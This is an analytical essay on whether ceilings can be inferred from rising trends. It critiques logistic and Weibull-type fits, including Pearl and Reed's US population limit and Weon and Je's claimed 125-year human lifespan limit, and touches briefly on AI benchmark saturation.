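# Can a Ceiling Be Read Off a Rising Trend? Weibull Limits to Human Lifespan and Fitted Limits to AI Capability

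## Survival curves, S-curves and what a ceiling is

A ceiling is a finite upper limit on a quantity that has been rising. Demographers look for ceilings on human lifespan, and technology forecasters look for them on the performance of machines, including artificial intelligence (AI). Both groups commonly fit a curve to the data so far and read off the level at which it flattens. For example, a Weibull-type fit to Swedish life tables yields a limit to human lifespan near 125 years. A sigmoid fitted to the growth of AI time horizons (the time people need for the tasks that an AI system can complete) yields a level at which that growth would stop.

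Some of the mortality limits are old enough to check against later data, so they may help in judging the newer AI limits. How much they help depends partly on the mathematics of the survival curve and the logistic curve, and partly on what each limit applies to.

### From death rates to a survival curve

A period life table shows how many people would survive to each age if they faced the death rates of a single calendar year throughout their lives. It starts with an imaginary group of newborns, usually 100,000, and applies the death rate of infants in that year. The survivors then face the rate for one-year-olds in the same year, and so on up the ages. If the infant death rate is 0.3 per cent, 99,700 reach their first birthday, and if the rate for one-year-olds is 0.02 per cent, 99,680 reach their second. No real group lives through such a table, because a child born today will face, at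 sixty, the death rates of sixty years from now. A series of period tables, one for each year, shows how mortality has changed.

The survival function S(x) is the share of the group still alive at age x. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and the area under it is life expectancy at birth, the mean age at death in the table. The hazard h(x) is the rate of death at age x among those who have reached that age. *In Search of Limits*, by the demographer Wilmoth, defines it as the density of deaths at age x divided by S(x). A hazard of 0.1 per year at age 85 means roughly one in ten 85-year-olds dies before turning 86. Each function can be calculated from the other, because S(x) equals e raised to the power of minus the hazard accumulated up to age x.

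A table has a separate death rate for every age. A parametric model replaces them with a formula that has a few adjustable constants, and the standard Weibull model, which engineers also use for the failure of machine parts, has two:

S(x) = exp(−(x/α)^β)

The scale α is the characteristic life. At x = α the exponent is −1 whatever the value of β, so α is always the age at which survival has fallen to 1/e, about 37 per cent. The shape β governs how deaths spread around that age. The hazard that follows from the formula is

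h(x) = (β/α)(x/α)^(β−1)

With β = 1 the hazard is constant, and an old person is no more likely to die in the next year than a young one. Above 1 the hazard rises with age, and below 1 it falls. At β = 10 a doubling of age multiplies the hazard by 2^9, or 512. A few invented populations of 1,000 newborns show both constants at work:

| α (years) | β | Alive at 60 | Alive at 85 | Alive at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
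| 85 | 1 | 494 | 368 | 308 |
| 85 | 5 | 839 | 368 | 105 |
| 85 | 10 | 970 | 368 | 6 |
| 95 | 10 | 990 | 720 | 188 |

Raising β with α fixed makes the curve more rectangular, so more people reach 60 and far fewer reach 100. Raising α with β fixed stretches the whole curve to the right, and life expectancy in the last two rows rises from about 81 years to about 90. Ages at death can bunch closer together while the entire distribution moves to higher ages, so Wilmoth warns against reading a rising β across a sequence of life tables as a sign that a population is approaching a limit.

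The two-constant model describes human mortality only roughly. Whenever β is above 1, its hazard starts at zero, so it misses infant deaths. For adults, demographers more often start from the Gompertz model, in which the hazard rises exponentially with age. Wilmoth reports that even this model has the wrong shape for the very old, because the observed hazard keeps rising after age 75 or 80 but at a decreasing rate.

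Neither model includes an age that nobody can pass. The Weibull hazard is finite at every finite age, so S(x) becomes extremely small but never reaches zero. Any maximum lifespan derived from a Weibull-type analysis must therefore come from an addition to the standard formula or from extrapolating an apparent trend in its constants.

### Life expectancy, the oldest recorded age and the endpoint

A "limit to human life" can be a limit on the average, the record or the endpoint. The average is life expectancy. The record is the oldest verified age at death, currently 122 years. The endpoint, which demographers write as ω, is the age beyond which the probability of survival is exactly zero. Wilmoth blames much of the confusion in the debate on the term "life span", which writers have used for all three.

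An endpoint restricts the other two quantities only loosely. If nobody could live past 125, life expectancy could still rise by decades before the endpoint limited it. There may also be a lowest set of death rates that a large population could reach under the best conditions, and life expectancy would then have an upper limit. But Wilmoth notes that this need not imply a finite maximum age, because a lucky few could always live past any given age.

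The record is the weakest evidence of the three about limits, since it depends on how many people there have been. In the Weibull population with α = 85 and β = 10, which has no endpoint, one person in a thousand lives past about 103, one in a million past 110.5, and one in a billion past 115. A larger population therefore tends to have a higher record even if its members age in the same way. A record can stand for decades when the curve has no endpoint, and it can keep rising when there is an endpoint somewhat above it.

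An endpoint ω exists only if the hazard rises towards infinity as age approaches ω. Wilmoth finds this implausible, because it would mean that survival to ω is possible and survival to ω plus one day is not. He adds that the data could not settle the matter. When he wrote, there were too few verified deaths above 110 to compute reliable death rates at those ages, and a hazard that rose steadily and then shot up just beyond the observed ages would have left no trace. He proposes asking whether a limit is in sight rather than whether one exists somewhere, because anyone can assert or deny a limit far beyond experience without risk of refutation.

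### Ceilings of a measure, of a design and of an ability

Apart from the choice of quantity, there is the question of where a ceiling comes from.

Some ceilings are properties of the measure itself. The share of children who survive to age five cannot exceed 100 per cent, and in rich countries it has flattened just below that figure. This flattening is not evidence about how long people can live. AI researchers measure progress largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems scored as a percentage, so those scores cannot exceed 100 per cent either. When scores crowd near the top, researchers call the benchmark saturated. They can no longer use it to distinguish a strong system from a stronger one, though the systems may be improving as fast as before.

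Other ceilings apply only to one design or method. In Wilmoth's account of American mortality, which draws on the demographer Eileen Crimmins, death rates fell very fast around the 1940s, in part because antibiotics and sulfa drugs brought infectious diseases under control. By the mid-1950s those drugs could reduce mortality little further. The decline slowed considerably for women and nearly stopped for men until about 1968. It then resumed as deaths from heart disease and stroke fell, thanks to changes in smoking and diet as well as better medical care. An analyst who fitted a levelling curve to male death rates in 1965 would have found a real plateau, but it was the ceiling of only one way of reducing mortality.

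The third possibility is a ceiling on the underlying ability, whatever the method, such as the longest any human could live or the hardest task any AI system could complete. This is what people usually mean by a limit, and it is the hardest ceiling to infer from a trend, because the trend reflects only the methods people have tried. Even in demography this limit is conditional, since Wilmoth asks about the human population with its current genetic composition and excludes successful genetic engineering. His limit, if there is one, is therefore also the limit of a design, though one that has hardly changed over the period of the data.

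### The logistic curve

Survival curves describe one population at one time. To describe a quantity that rises over time and then levels off, forecasters usually turn to the logistic curve, the best known of the S-shaped curves or sigmoids. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed it for population growth and named it in 1845, and his work then fell into oblivion. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints the reasoning by which the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed arrived at the same curve in 1920. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its present size and also to the capacity still unused. In symbols, with y for the quantity, k for the initial growth rate and L for the ceiling:

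dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

The solution, for a quantity that starts at y₀, is

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) e^(−kt))

L is the asymptote, the value the curve approaches but never passes. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is L/2, and the curve is symmetrical around that point.

The ceiling enters the equation only through the factor 1 − y/L. The percentage growth rate is 1 per cent below its initial value when y is 1 per cent of L, and 10 per cent below when y is 10 per cent of L. Estimating L from early data therefore requires measuring this small decline accurately.

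Two S-curves illustrate the difficulty. Both start at 0.1 with a growth rate of 1, but one has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 100.

| Time | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 95.7 |

At time 2 both quantities have grown about sevenfold and differ by only 6 per cent, even though one ceiling is ten times the other. Measurement error of that size would hide the difference. By time 5 the curves are easy to tell apart, but the lower one has already passed its inflection point, at about time 4.6.

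The table also makes the forecaster's task look easier than it is, because it treats the starting value and the growth rate as known. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them too, and a small change in either can have much the same effect on the curve as a large change in the ceiling. If the lower curve starts at 0.0975 and grows at a rate of 1.06, it stays within 4 per cent of the ceiling-100 curve until time 3, by which point the quantity has grown nearly twentyfold.

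In principle, exact data would solve this, because three error-free points determine a logistic curve completely. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, but argue that it works only if the process really is logistic, which early data cannot establish. They replace the factor 1 − y/L in the logistic equation, where L is the ceiling, with one that stays at exactly 1 until y reaches L/2 and then declines. Growth is then purely exponential up to half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide until the lowest reaches its halfway point, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before then could not tell them apart.

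Real processes can behave this way. The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and if later buyers differ from them, sales to the enthusiasts contain no information about how many others will follow. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to those sales will still get a definite ceiling, but it is definite only because of the formula chosen. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

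### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

If the process is logistic, simulation can show how the error in the ceiling depends on the share of the curve that the data cover. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, did this with Alain Debecker on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994) gives the rule of thumb that the error is below 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, when at least half of the curve is observed and each data point is accurate to better than 10 per cent. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis 2007) restates the result with 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence level is best taken as approximate. The rule is fairly encouraging for a forecaster at the midpoint, but it does not cover one who is well short of it. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) cites the stricter opinion that no estimate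 of the final level is trustworthy before the midpoint.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also found, in tests on synthetic data, that the confidence region for a logistic curve's ceiling was extremely wide when the observations came from only the early and middle part of the curve.

COVID-19 outbreaks that had already ended in several Chinese regions allowed a test of S-curve predictions on real data. In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) cut each outbreak's data off at successive days, fitted an S-curve to the shortened series and compared the predicted total with the true one. When the fitted curve put the outbreak at its halfway point, the predicted total was 1.3 to 1.7 times the true total. When it put the outbreak between a third and a half of the way through, the prediction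 was at most twice the true total. Much earlier than that, predictions were typically 5 to 30 times the true total, and sometimes higher.

These errors are overestimates, whereas Modis warns of underestimates. In his experience, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, so he keeps the fit with the highest reasonable ceiling. The conflict may come partly from the formula. Tátrai and Várallyay used a variant that approaches its ceiling much more slowly than a true logistic, which leaves more growth still to come. If so, the direction of the error depends on the choice of formula, which is hard to make from early data.

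Sandberg and colleagues also refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as each new observation arrived. Until the real turning point, the estimated inflection kept landing close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve inflects at half its asymptote, so such a fit puts the ceiling at about twice the current level, no matter when the forecaster makes it. This pattern is useful for judging any published sigmoid.

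A visible slowdown does not remove the problem. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) modelled the Covid-19 epidemic in Spain, with people moving in and out of confinement. Lockdown bends the curve of infections in every version of the model. If confinement is strict enough, infections peak. Otherwise they keep growing at a slower exponential rate, and for some time the two cases look alike. Fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave only a 26 per cent probability of a peak under the existing measures. Infections peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, so the peak does not clearly show that the forecast was wrong. The stronger evidence comes from error-free artificial data generated from the model itself, where the growing phase alone still left a wide range of possible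 futures.

### Pearl and Reed's limit for the United States

Pearl and Reed's own use of the logistic curve is among the best-documented ceilings of this sort, and they worked under conditions that most forecasters would envy. They had thirteen censuses, from 1790 to 1910, and a quantity that the government counted with some care. The fitted curve, as Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give it, is

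y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 e^(−0.0313t))

with y in millions and t in years from 1780. The ceiling for the continental United States was thus about 197 million people. The formula puts the inflection point in 1914, just after the last census in the data, and the ceiling at 2.1 times the population of 1910. The data covered 47 per cent of the fitted curve, close to the half that Modis's rule requires.

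The curve's first two forecasts were close. It predicted 107.4 million people for 1920, when the census counted 105.7 million, and 122.4 million for 1930, when the census counted 122.7 million. Its forecast for 1940 was too high, at 136.3 million against a count of 131.4 million. Pearl and colleagues then fitted a new curve to all sixteen censuses, and the ceiling dropped to 184 million. They observed that both curves fitted the record very well, and declined to say which would forecast 1950 better.

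The original curve came closer to the 1950 population than the revised one, but both were too low. The annual estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population* table give 151.9 million residents in July 1950, where the original curve had 148.7 million and the revised one 143.8 million. Two decades of accurate forecasts had not been evidence for the ceiling, and the additional data had lowered a limit that was already too low. The population passed the revised limit of 184 million between July 1961 and July 1962, and the original limit of 197.27 million between July 1966 and July 1967. These estimates include Alaska and Hawaii, which Pearl and Reed had left out. Without the roughly one million people there, the population would have passed the original limit some months later. By 2002 the country had 288 million residents, 46 per cent more than the original limit, and was still growing by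 about 1 per cent a year.

Pearl and Reed wrote that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no serious change in the climatic, biological, economic or social circumstances of its growth, and that they would derive a new curve if such a change occurred. Modis attaches much the same condition to his forecasts, which hold as long as the kinds of event that occurred during the period of the data keep occurring. The condition is reasonable, but it means that Pearl and Reed's 197 million was a ceiling for the United States as the country had worked between 1790 and 1910, not a limit on the number of people the territory could hold. It also makes the forecast hard to use, because someone has to recognise the change of circumstances when it comes. In 1940, after the new census, Pearl and colleagues wrote that they could not yet tell a passing fluctuation from the start of a different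 trend.

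## A Weibull-type fit to Swedish life tables: a limit near 125 years

Pearl and Reed's ceiling followed from their choice of a logistic curve, which always has an asymptote. The standard Weibull model has no maximum age, so an analyst has to modify it to get one. In 2004 Byung Mook Weon let the model's exponent vary with age and obtained a limit of about 124 years. Weon and Jung Ho Je later applied the method to thirty years of life tables for Swedish women in *Predicting human lifespan limits* (2010), and concluded that human lifespan is approaching "a true limit around 125 years".

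### An exponent that changes with age

Weon, in *Analysis of trends in human longevity by new model*, started from the shape of human survival curves. Survival drops quickly in the first years of life and then much more slowly, as in a Weibull curve with an exponent below 1. In old age it collapses, as in a Weibull curve with an exponent far above 1. No constant exponent gives both, so Weon wrote

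S(x) = exp(−(x/α)^β(x))

Here α is still the characteristic life, but the exponent β(x) varies with age. In typical human life tables it rises from about 0.5 in infancy to about 10. Machine parts usually have a constant exponent, and Weon attributes the difference to living bodies' ability to repair themselves and adapt.

To find β(x), one reads α off the life table, as the age at which survival has fallen to 1/e, and solves the formula for the exponent at every other age:

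β(x) = ln(−ln S(x)) / ln(x/α)

For Swedish women in 2007, α is 88.57 years and about 1.69 per cent of the table's newborns reach 100. The numerator is ln(4.08), or 1.406, and the denominator is ln(100/88.57), or 0.1214, so β(100) is about 11.6. At x = α both logarithms are zero, so the exponent is undefined. The computed values are unreliable near that age, and Weon and Je fitted only the smooth part of the curve above ages 94 to 97.

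Up to this point the method involves no assumptions. One can convert any survival curve into β(x) and back without losing information, so the formula's ability to reproduce human survival is no evidence for it. *Tyrannosaurs as long-lived species* uses the same function to describe the survival of tyrannosaurs.

The assumption comes with the choice of a simple equation for β(x). Below age 80 a rising straight line works well, and the model is then close to the Gompertz model. Beyond the characteristic life β(x) levels off and bends downwards. Weon and Je describe the bend with a quadratic:

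β(x) = −β₀ + β₁x − β₂x²

The larger β₂ is, the more sharply the exponent bends. Without the downward bend there would be no limit.

### Where the modelled hazard reaches zero

The hazard is the slope of the accumulated hazard, which is −ln S(x), or (x/α)^β(x) in this model. Written as e^(β(x) ln(x/α)), the expression is easy to differentiate, and the result is

h(x) = (x/α)^β(x) × [β(x)/x + β′(x) ln(x/α)]

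where β′(x) is the slope of the exponent. The factor in front of the bracket is always positive, so the bracket decides the sign. If β is constant, its slope is zero, and what remains is the standard Weibull hazard. At ages above α, however, ln(x/α) is positive, and once the exponent has begun to fall its slope is negative. The second term in the bracket then subtracts from the first, and it grows with age until the two cancel. That happens at the age ω where

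β(ω) = −ω ln(ω/α) β′(ω)

The formula gives a negative death rate at ages above ω. Since no death rate can be negative, Weon and Je take ω to be the maximum human lifespan.

Their quadratic for Swedish women in 2007 has β₀ = 26.32347, β₁ = 0.78810 and β₂ = 0.00409. With α = 88.57, it gives these values:

| Age | β(x) | Alive per 100 million births | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 11.63 | 10.4 million | 0.28 |
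| 100 | 11.59 | 1.7 million | 0.46 |
| 105 | 11.33 | 103,000 | 0.66 |
| 110 | 10.88 | 2,600 | 0.79 |
| 115 | 10.22 | 55 | 0.71 |
| 120 | 9.35 | 3.7 | 0.33 |
| 122.9 | 8.76 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 125 | 8.28 | 2.9 | −0.25 |
| 130 | 7.01 | 40 | −0.76 |

The hazard reaches zero at 122.9 years. Weon and Je give 122.86, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the published coefficients.

At ω, survival is still about 2 in 100 million, and it rises in the next rows. A negative hazard means that the number of survivors grows with age, so by 130 the model has about eighteen times as many people alive as at 122.9. At 149.7 the exponent reaches zero. Anything raised to the power zero is 1, so S(x) is again 1/e, and 37 per cent of newborns are alive, the same share as at 88.57.

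The rows before the limit are odd too. The hazard peaks near age 111, a figure Weon and Je also report, and then falls to zero at ω. With these coefficients, a woman of 100 has a 62 per cent chance of living another year, and a woman of 120 has a 76 per cent chance.

This is close to the opposite of what demographers mean by an endpoint. As Wilmoth showed, an age that nobody can pass requires a hazard that rises towards infinity. Weon acknowledges the difference in *Demographic trajectories for supercentenarians*, which lists the usual definitions, in which survival is zero or the hazard is infinite, and then proposes another, in which the hazard is zero at the maximum age because survival is not zero. But an age at which nobody dies is not a limit to life. A more natural reading is that the quadratic stops describing human mortality somewhere before ω, and that the failure only becomes impossible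 to overlook at ω.

### A curve fitted to a curve

Weon and Je support the extrapolation mainly with the quality of the fit. For the Swedish tables, r², the share of the variation that the quadratic reproduces, is above 0.994 in every year and 0.999 in 2007. In *Mortality decline and mathematical limit of longevity*, Weon had already conceded that extending a fit from ages below 110 to higher ages "may be arguable", but thought it reasonable because the fit was so reliable.

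The data at those ages are themselves the product of a formula, which weakens this argument considerably. Weon and Je took their tables from the Human Mortality Database, a standard collection run by demographers in Berkeley and Rostock. Deaths at very high ages are few, and rates computed from them jump about. The protocol of the Human Mortality Database (2021) therefore replaces the observed rates in period tables with a smooth curve. In every table it does so from age 95 at the latest, and the single years of age stop at 109. The curve is the Kannisto model, a logistic curve for the hazard:

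h(x) = a e^(b(x−80)) / (1 + a e^(b(x−80)))

The Kannisto curve has an asymptote at a hazard of 1 per year, and the protocol constrains it so that death rates cannot decline above age 80. Weon and Je used an earlier edition of the database, whose smoothing may have differed in detail. If the smoothing was similar, they fitted their quadratic almost entirely to Kannisto curves, and a high r² shows mainly that one smooth curve can approximate another across a fifteen-year age range.

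To check how much the limit depends on this procedure, we can apply it to an invented population. The population's hazard follows the Kannisto formula exactly, at 0.04 per year at age 80 and 0.145 at age 90, and its characteristic life is 88.57 years, like that of Swedish women in 2007. Its hazard rises forever towards 1, so it has no maximum age. Weon and Je's procedure, with a quadratic fitted between ages 95 and 110, nevertheless gives a limit of about 125 years, with an r² above 0.999.

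The procedure thus finds a limit near 125 years in a population constructed to have none. Real humans may still have a limit, but an ω of 125 from such tables is no evidence of one, because the fit would give the same number either way.

Rootzén and Zholud (2017) object in *Human life is unlimited* that earlier studies, including Weon and Je (2009), used Dutch or Swedish data in which nobody had lived past 112. To say anything about a limit at 122 or beyond, the analyst must extend the curve at least ten years past the data, through ages where the risk of death in most years is around one half.

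### A limit that falls as people live longer

The Swedish results have a more surprising feature than their level. As women lived longer, the calculated limit came down:

| Year | Characteristic life α | Limit ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 84.84 | 132.95 |
| 1987 | 86.30 | 128.30 |
| 1997 | 87.67 | 125.59 |
| 2002 | 87.83 | 123.75 |
| 2005 | 88.53 | 125.19 |
| 2007 | 88.57 | 122.86 |

Over thirty years, α rose by 3.7 years and ω fell by 10.1 years. The "limit around 125" is roughly the average ω over the last decade, and the latest value was already two years below it.

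Weon (2004), in *Ultimate limit to human longevity*, had found the same pattern in tables for both sexes together from Sweden, Switzerland and Japan, and called it the "complementarity of longevity". In the formula, a higher exponent improves survival below the characteristic life α, where x/α is less than 1, and worsens it above α, where x/α is greater than 1. A population that survives as well as possible at every age will therefore have an exponent that rises up to α and falls afterwards. Weon and Je call this the "maximum survival tendency" and regard it as a basic biological feature. As survival improves, the exponent bends down more sharply, and the modelled hazard reaches zero at an earlier age.

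The algebra is correct, but it does not depend on any biology. If very old people survive better, the exponent at those ages is lower, and a quadratic through lower values tends to reach its breaking point sooner. Better survival at age 100 therefore tends to lower the model's supposed maximum lifespan. If there were a real limit, fewer deaths at 100 would leave it unchanged or show that it was higher than people had thought.

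An invented population with higher mortality has a Kannisto hazard of 0.06 at age 80 and 0.18 at age 90, and the characteristic life of Swedish women in 1977. The procedure gives it a limit of about 127 years, compared with 125 for the invented population with lower mortality. The calculated limit falls as mortality improves, even though neither population has a maximum age. This fall is much smaller than the ten-year fall in the Swedish tables, so the choice of formulas may explain only part of the Swedish result.

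If complementarity were a general principle, it should also hold across countries. Weon and Je published results for women in 28 countries, using life tables for 2005 to 2007. In the five countries with the longest characteristic lives (Japan, France, Switzerland, Spain and Italy), the limits average 127.9 years. In the five with the shortest (Russia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania), they average 125.8. The longer-lived populations have the higher limits, whereas complementarity implies they should have the lower ones. Limits vary widely between individual countries, and Hungary's is ten years above Bulgaria's although the two have similar characteristic lives.

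The longer Swedish record fits no better. *Complementarity principle on human longevity*, Weon's fullest account of the idea, gives quadratic coefficients for both sexes together at ten-year intervals from 1861 to 2001. The sharpness of the bend, β₂, was 0.00343 in 1951, fell to 0.00125 in 1961 and was back up to 0.00367 in 2001. With a characteristic life of about 80 years at mid-century, the coefficients imply a limit of about 118 years in 1951 and about 132 in 1961. Nothing in Swedish life changed in that decade that could have raised the biological maximum by fourteen years. The decline after 1977 looks like a return from an unusually high point.

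Weon presented statistical support for the principle. Across the Swiss tables from 1876 to 2002, a curve relating the limit, ω, to β₂ has an r² of 0.975. But ω is calculated from β₂ and the other constants of the same quadratic, so we would expect the two to be closely related whatever causes the bend.

A falling limit also raises the question of where it will stop. Weon answered in 2004 with a second curve, fitted to the limits themselves:

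ω ≈ 124.0 + 183.1 × e^(−β₂/0.0004)

As the bend becomes sharper, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving 124. The "ultimate limit" is the asymptote of a curve drawn through limits that are themselves extrapolations. It also depends on the choice of countries. The account of complementarity gives 123.9 years for Switzerland alone and 122.7 for Switzerland and Sweden together. The 2007 value for Swedish women was more than a year below the floor of 124, although the comparison is inexact because the earlier analysis combined the sexes.

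The 2010 paper no longer has a floor for the limit. Weon and Je fitted straight lines to the constants of the quadratic from 1977 to 2007, along with a linear formula that converts those constants into the limit, ω. If those lines continue, the limit drops below 122.45, the age Jeanne Calment of France reached in 1997, by about 2016 and is near 119 by 2050. Weon and Je did not make this forecast. They wrote that the limit was approaching 125, but the limit implied by their trend lines falls past 125 without slowing much.

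The steady decline in the limit, which was the reason for thinking that lifespans were approaching a barrier, did not continue in Sweden. The same calculation for Swedish women in the tables from 2010 to 2020 gives limits that average 123.8 years, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years and hardly any trend. For Japanese women the average is 125.4, about five years below the 130.3 that Weon and Je had found for 2006. The limit therefore stayed near 125, as they had predicted.

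The highest age at death in Sweden, meanwhile, had risen almost linearly for at least 130 years, Wilmoth reports. That rise is compatible with a limit above the current record, but a rising record and a falling limit would eventually meet, and the record so far shows no sign of this.

### Calment's age as a test

Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, or 122.45 years. Weon thought it meaningful that a limit calculated from ordinary life tables was so close to her age. Her life is consistent with a limit of 124, 125 or 126 years, but it came within about 1.5 to 3.5 years of contradicting the general claim.

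Several of the limits are lower than the age Jeanne Calment reached, 122. Weon and Je's limit is 119.8 years for Icelandic women and 121.1 for Bulgarian women. If ω is a barrier set by human biology, as the papers suggest, it cannot be lower than an age someone has reached, whatever their nationality. The 2007 limit for Sweden is only five months above Calment's age, and the Swedish figure moved by more than two years between 2005 and 2007.

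A defender could answer that the national figures are noisy estimates of one common limit, best estimated by their average of 126.5 years. Iceland has few inhabitants, and the Bulgarian fit is the poorest of the 28, with an r² of 0.954. This is a fair reply, but the 28 limits run from 119.8 to 134.5, so it implies that a single table may be off by about eight years in either direction and that the decimals in a value like 122.86 are meaningless. The reply also assumes that the errors cancel out. If the method biases every result towards 125, as the invented populations suggest, averaging does not help. And if the national differences are real, the maximum for the species is the highest national value, Ireland's 134.5, rather than the average.

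The method is nevertheless easy to repeat with public data and a spreadsheet, and converting survival curves to β(x) shows differences between populations at high ages that are hard to see in the curves themselves. It also captures the slower rise in mortality after 80, which the Gompertz model misses. At age 110, just above the ages in the fit, it agrees well with independent evidence. The 2007 coefficients imply that 2.6 women in 100,000 reach that age, and Rootzén and Zholud put the figure at about 2. From verified deaths of people over 110, they estimate that 47 per cent survive each further year, and the coefficients give 45 per cent for the year after the 110th birthday.

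Beyond that, the two accounts differ. Rootzén and Zholud found no change in the risk of death with age after 110, which amounts to a constant hazard of about 0.75 per year and no endpoint. In Weon and Je's model, the hazard drops to zero over the next dozen years. Oddly, a woman of 115 therefore has a better chance of reaching 122.9 under the model with a limit (about 4 per cent) than under the one without (about 0.3 per cent).

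Calment's life is some evidence for a falling hazard. She outlived the next oldest person in Rootzén and Zholud's data by more than three years, and they calculate that under a constant hazard there is only a 5 per cent chance that the oldest of 566 such people would live as long as she did. They mention a decline in mortality after about 118 as one possible explanation. Such a decline would support part of the Weon curve, but it would be a reason to expect longer lives. The evidence for it also rests on one person, and their conclusions stay the same when they leave her out.

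Weon tried to test the curve above 110 directly. Weon fitted the quadratic to ages 80 to 109 in an average of tables from eight countries and got a limit of 123.6 years. Adding verified deaths at ages 110 to 122 gave 123.0. The two limits are close, but Weon had first scaled the number of these very old people so that it joined the fitted curve at 110. Relative to the whole living population of the countries, the unscaled count was about 200 times too low. Much of that gap arises because the very old of the 1990s were born into much smaller populations and had lived through far higher death rates than those in the tables. The scaling is therefore defensible, but it means the data can test only the shape of the curve above 110, and at the last few ages that shape depends on Calment alone.

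The estimates from this line of work are also close together: 124 years in 2004, about 126 in 2009 from Swedish women's tables for 1950 to 2005, 125 in 2010, and 124 to 125 from the tables up to 2020. But they are not independent, because they all use the same quadratic and the same database, and all include Swedish tables.

Medical Xpress (2023) reported that nobody had passed Calment's age since 1997 and that the runner-up was three years younger. Nobody has exceeded the limit near 125 in the roughly two decades since Weon first proposed it, but that would almost certainly be true even if the limit were wrong. At a constant hazard of 0.75, only about one in 70,000 people who reach 110 would reach 125, and Rootzén and Zholud had 566 thoroughly verified cases from ten countries. Using a model with no limit, they forecast that the oldest person to die in western Europe, North America or Japan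 in the 25 years from 2018 would probably be between 119 and 128.

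## Announced limits to life expectancy and the record that passed them

Limits to life expectancy are easier to check than a limit to the human lifespan near 125, because statistical offices publish life expectancy figures every year. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) reviewed the limits researchers announced between 1928 and 1990. The countries with the highest life expectancy had passed them, on average five years after publication. Since then the rise in life expectancy has slowed, and a leading advocate of a ceiling now regards his view as confirmed.

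### Ways of calculating a limit

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin used the U.S. life table to estimate the lowest death rate that each age group could possibly reach. Together these rates gave a life expectancy of 64.75 years for both men and women, when the actual figure was about 57. Dublin excluded "radical innovations", so a later medical breakthrough would not have counted against the limit. But the limit had already been passed without one. Oeppen and Vaupel point out that non-Maori women in New Zealand had a life expectancy of 65.93 years in the life table for 1921. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, and in effect treated what seemed possible in the United States as the limit everywhere.

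In 1952 and again in 1978, the French demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat estimated a limit to life expectancy by removing causes of death from the calculation. The hazard of death at any age is the sum of the hazards from separate causes. Some causes are exogenous, such as infections and accidents, and a society might eliminate them. Others are endogenous, meaning that they come from the ageing of the body. He set the exogenous hazards to zero, computed a life table from the rest, and took the resulting life expectancy as the limit.

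Wilmoth objects that this calculation treats the causes as independent, so that a person saved from pneumonia faces the same risk of heart disease as anyone else of that age. If pneumonia mostly kills people who are already frail, the calculation exaggerates the gain and makes the limit too high. Assuming that endogenous mortality cannot be reduced makes the limit too low. This was probably the larger error, since the limits of this period proved too low. Wilmoth notes that death rates from supposedly endogenous causes vary widely between populations and over time. Deaths from heart disease and stroke, which the method treats as irreducible, fell after 1968.

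Other limits came from trends that converge. In 1975 the demographer Norman Ryder compared life expectancy with the spread of ages at death (the standard deviation divided by the mean) in a standard set of model life tables. The spread fell almost linearly as life expectancy rose (r² = 0.988 for women). If the line continued, the spread would reach zero at a life expectancy of 85.6 years for women and 82.5 for men, and everyone of the same sex would die at the same age. Ryder did not offer this as a forecast.

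In *Aging, natural death, and the compression of morbidity* (1980), the physician James Fries put the "ideal average life span" at about 85 years. He started from the claim that average life had risen from 47 to 73 years during the twentieth century while the maximum had not changed. As Wilmoth explains, Fries compared the expected age at death of newborns with that of people who had already reached various older ages. The figure for newborns was lower but rising faster, and if the trends continued, the figures would meet at 85 in about 2045.

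Newborns have a lower expected age at death than 65-year-olds only because some of them die before 65. The two figures would be equal if nobody died before that age. Even then, people over 65 could continue to live longer, and life expectancy at birth would keep rising. Wilmoth finds no reason why the trend lines for the two figures should run straight until they meet and then become flat.

*Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, a later review of Fries's thesis, acknowledges that extrapolations from more recent data put the meeting point later and higher. Waldron's *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (2005) lists a 2003 estimate by Fries of 87.8 years, for 2076. A February 2026 post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good*, instead uses life expectancy at birth and the age at which the yearly risk of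 death passes 50 per cent. These trends meet at 117, which is 32 years above Fries's original limit. The result depends heavily on which slowly rising quantity the analyst chooses as the upper line.

Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990), in *In search of Methuselah*, asked how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach various values between 80 and 120 years, and the answers discouraged them. The risk of death in adults doubles about every eight years of age, according to *Changing Concepts of Morbidity and Mortality in the Elderly Population*, so adding eight years to life expectancy means roughly halving the death rate at every age. Going from 80 to 120 years takes five halvings, a reduction of about 97 per cent.

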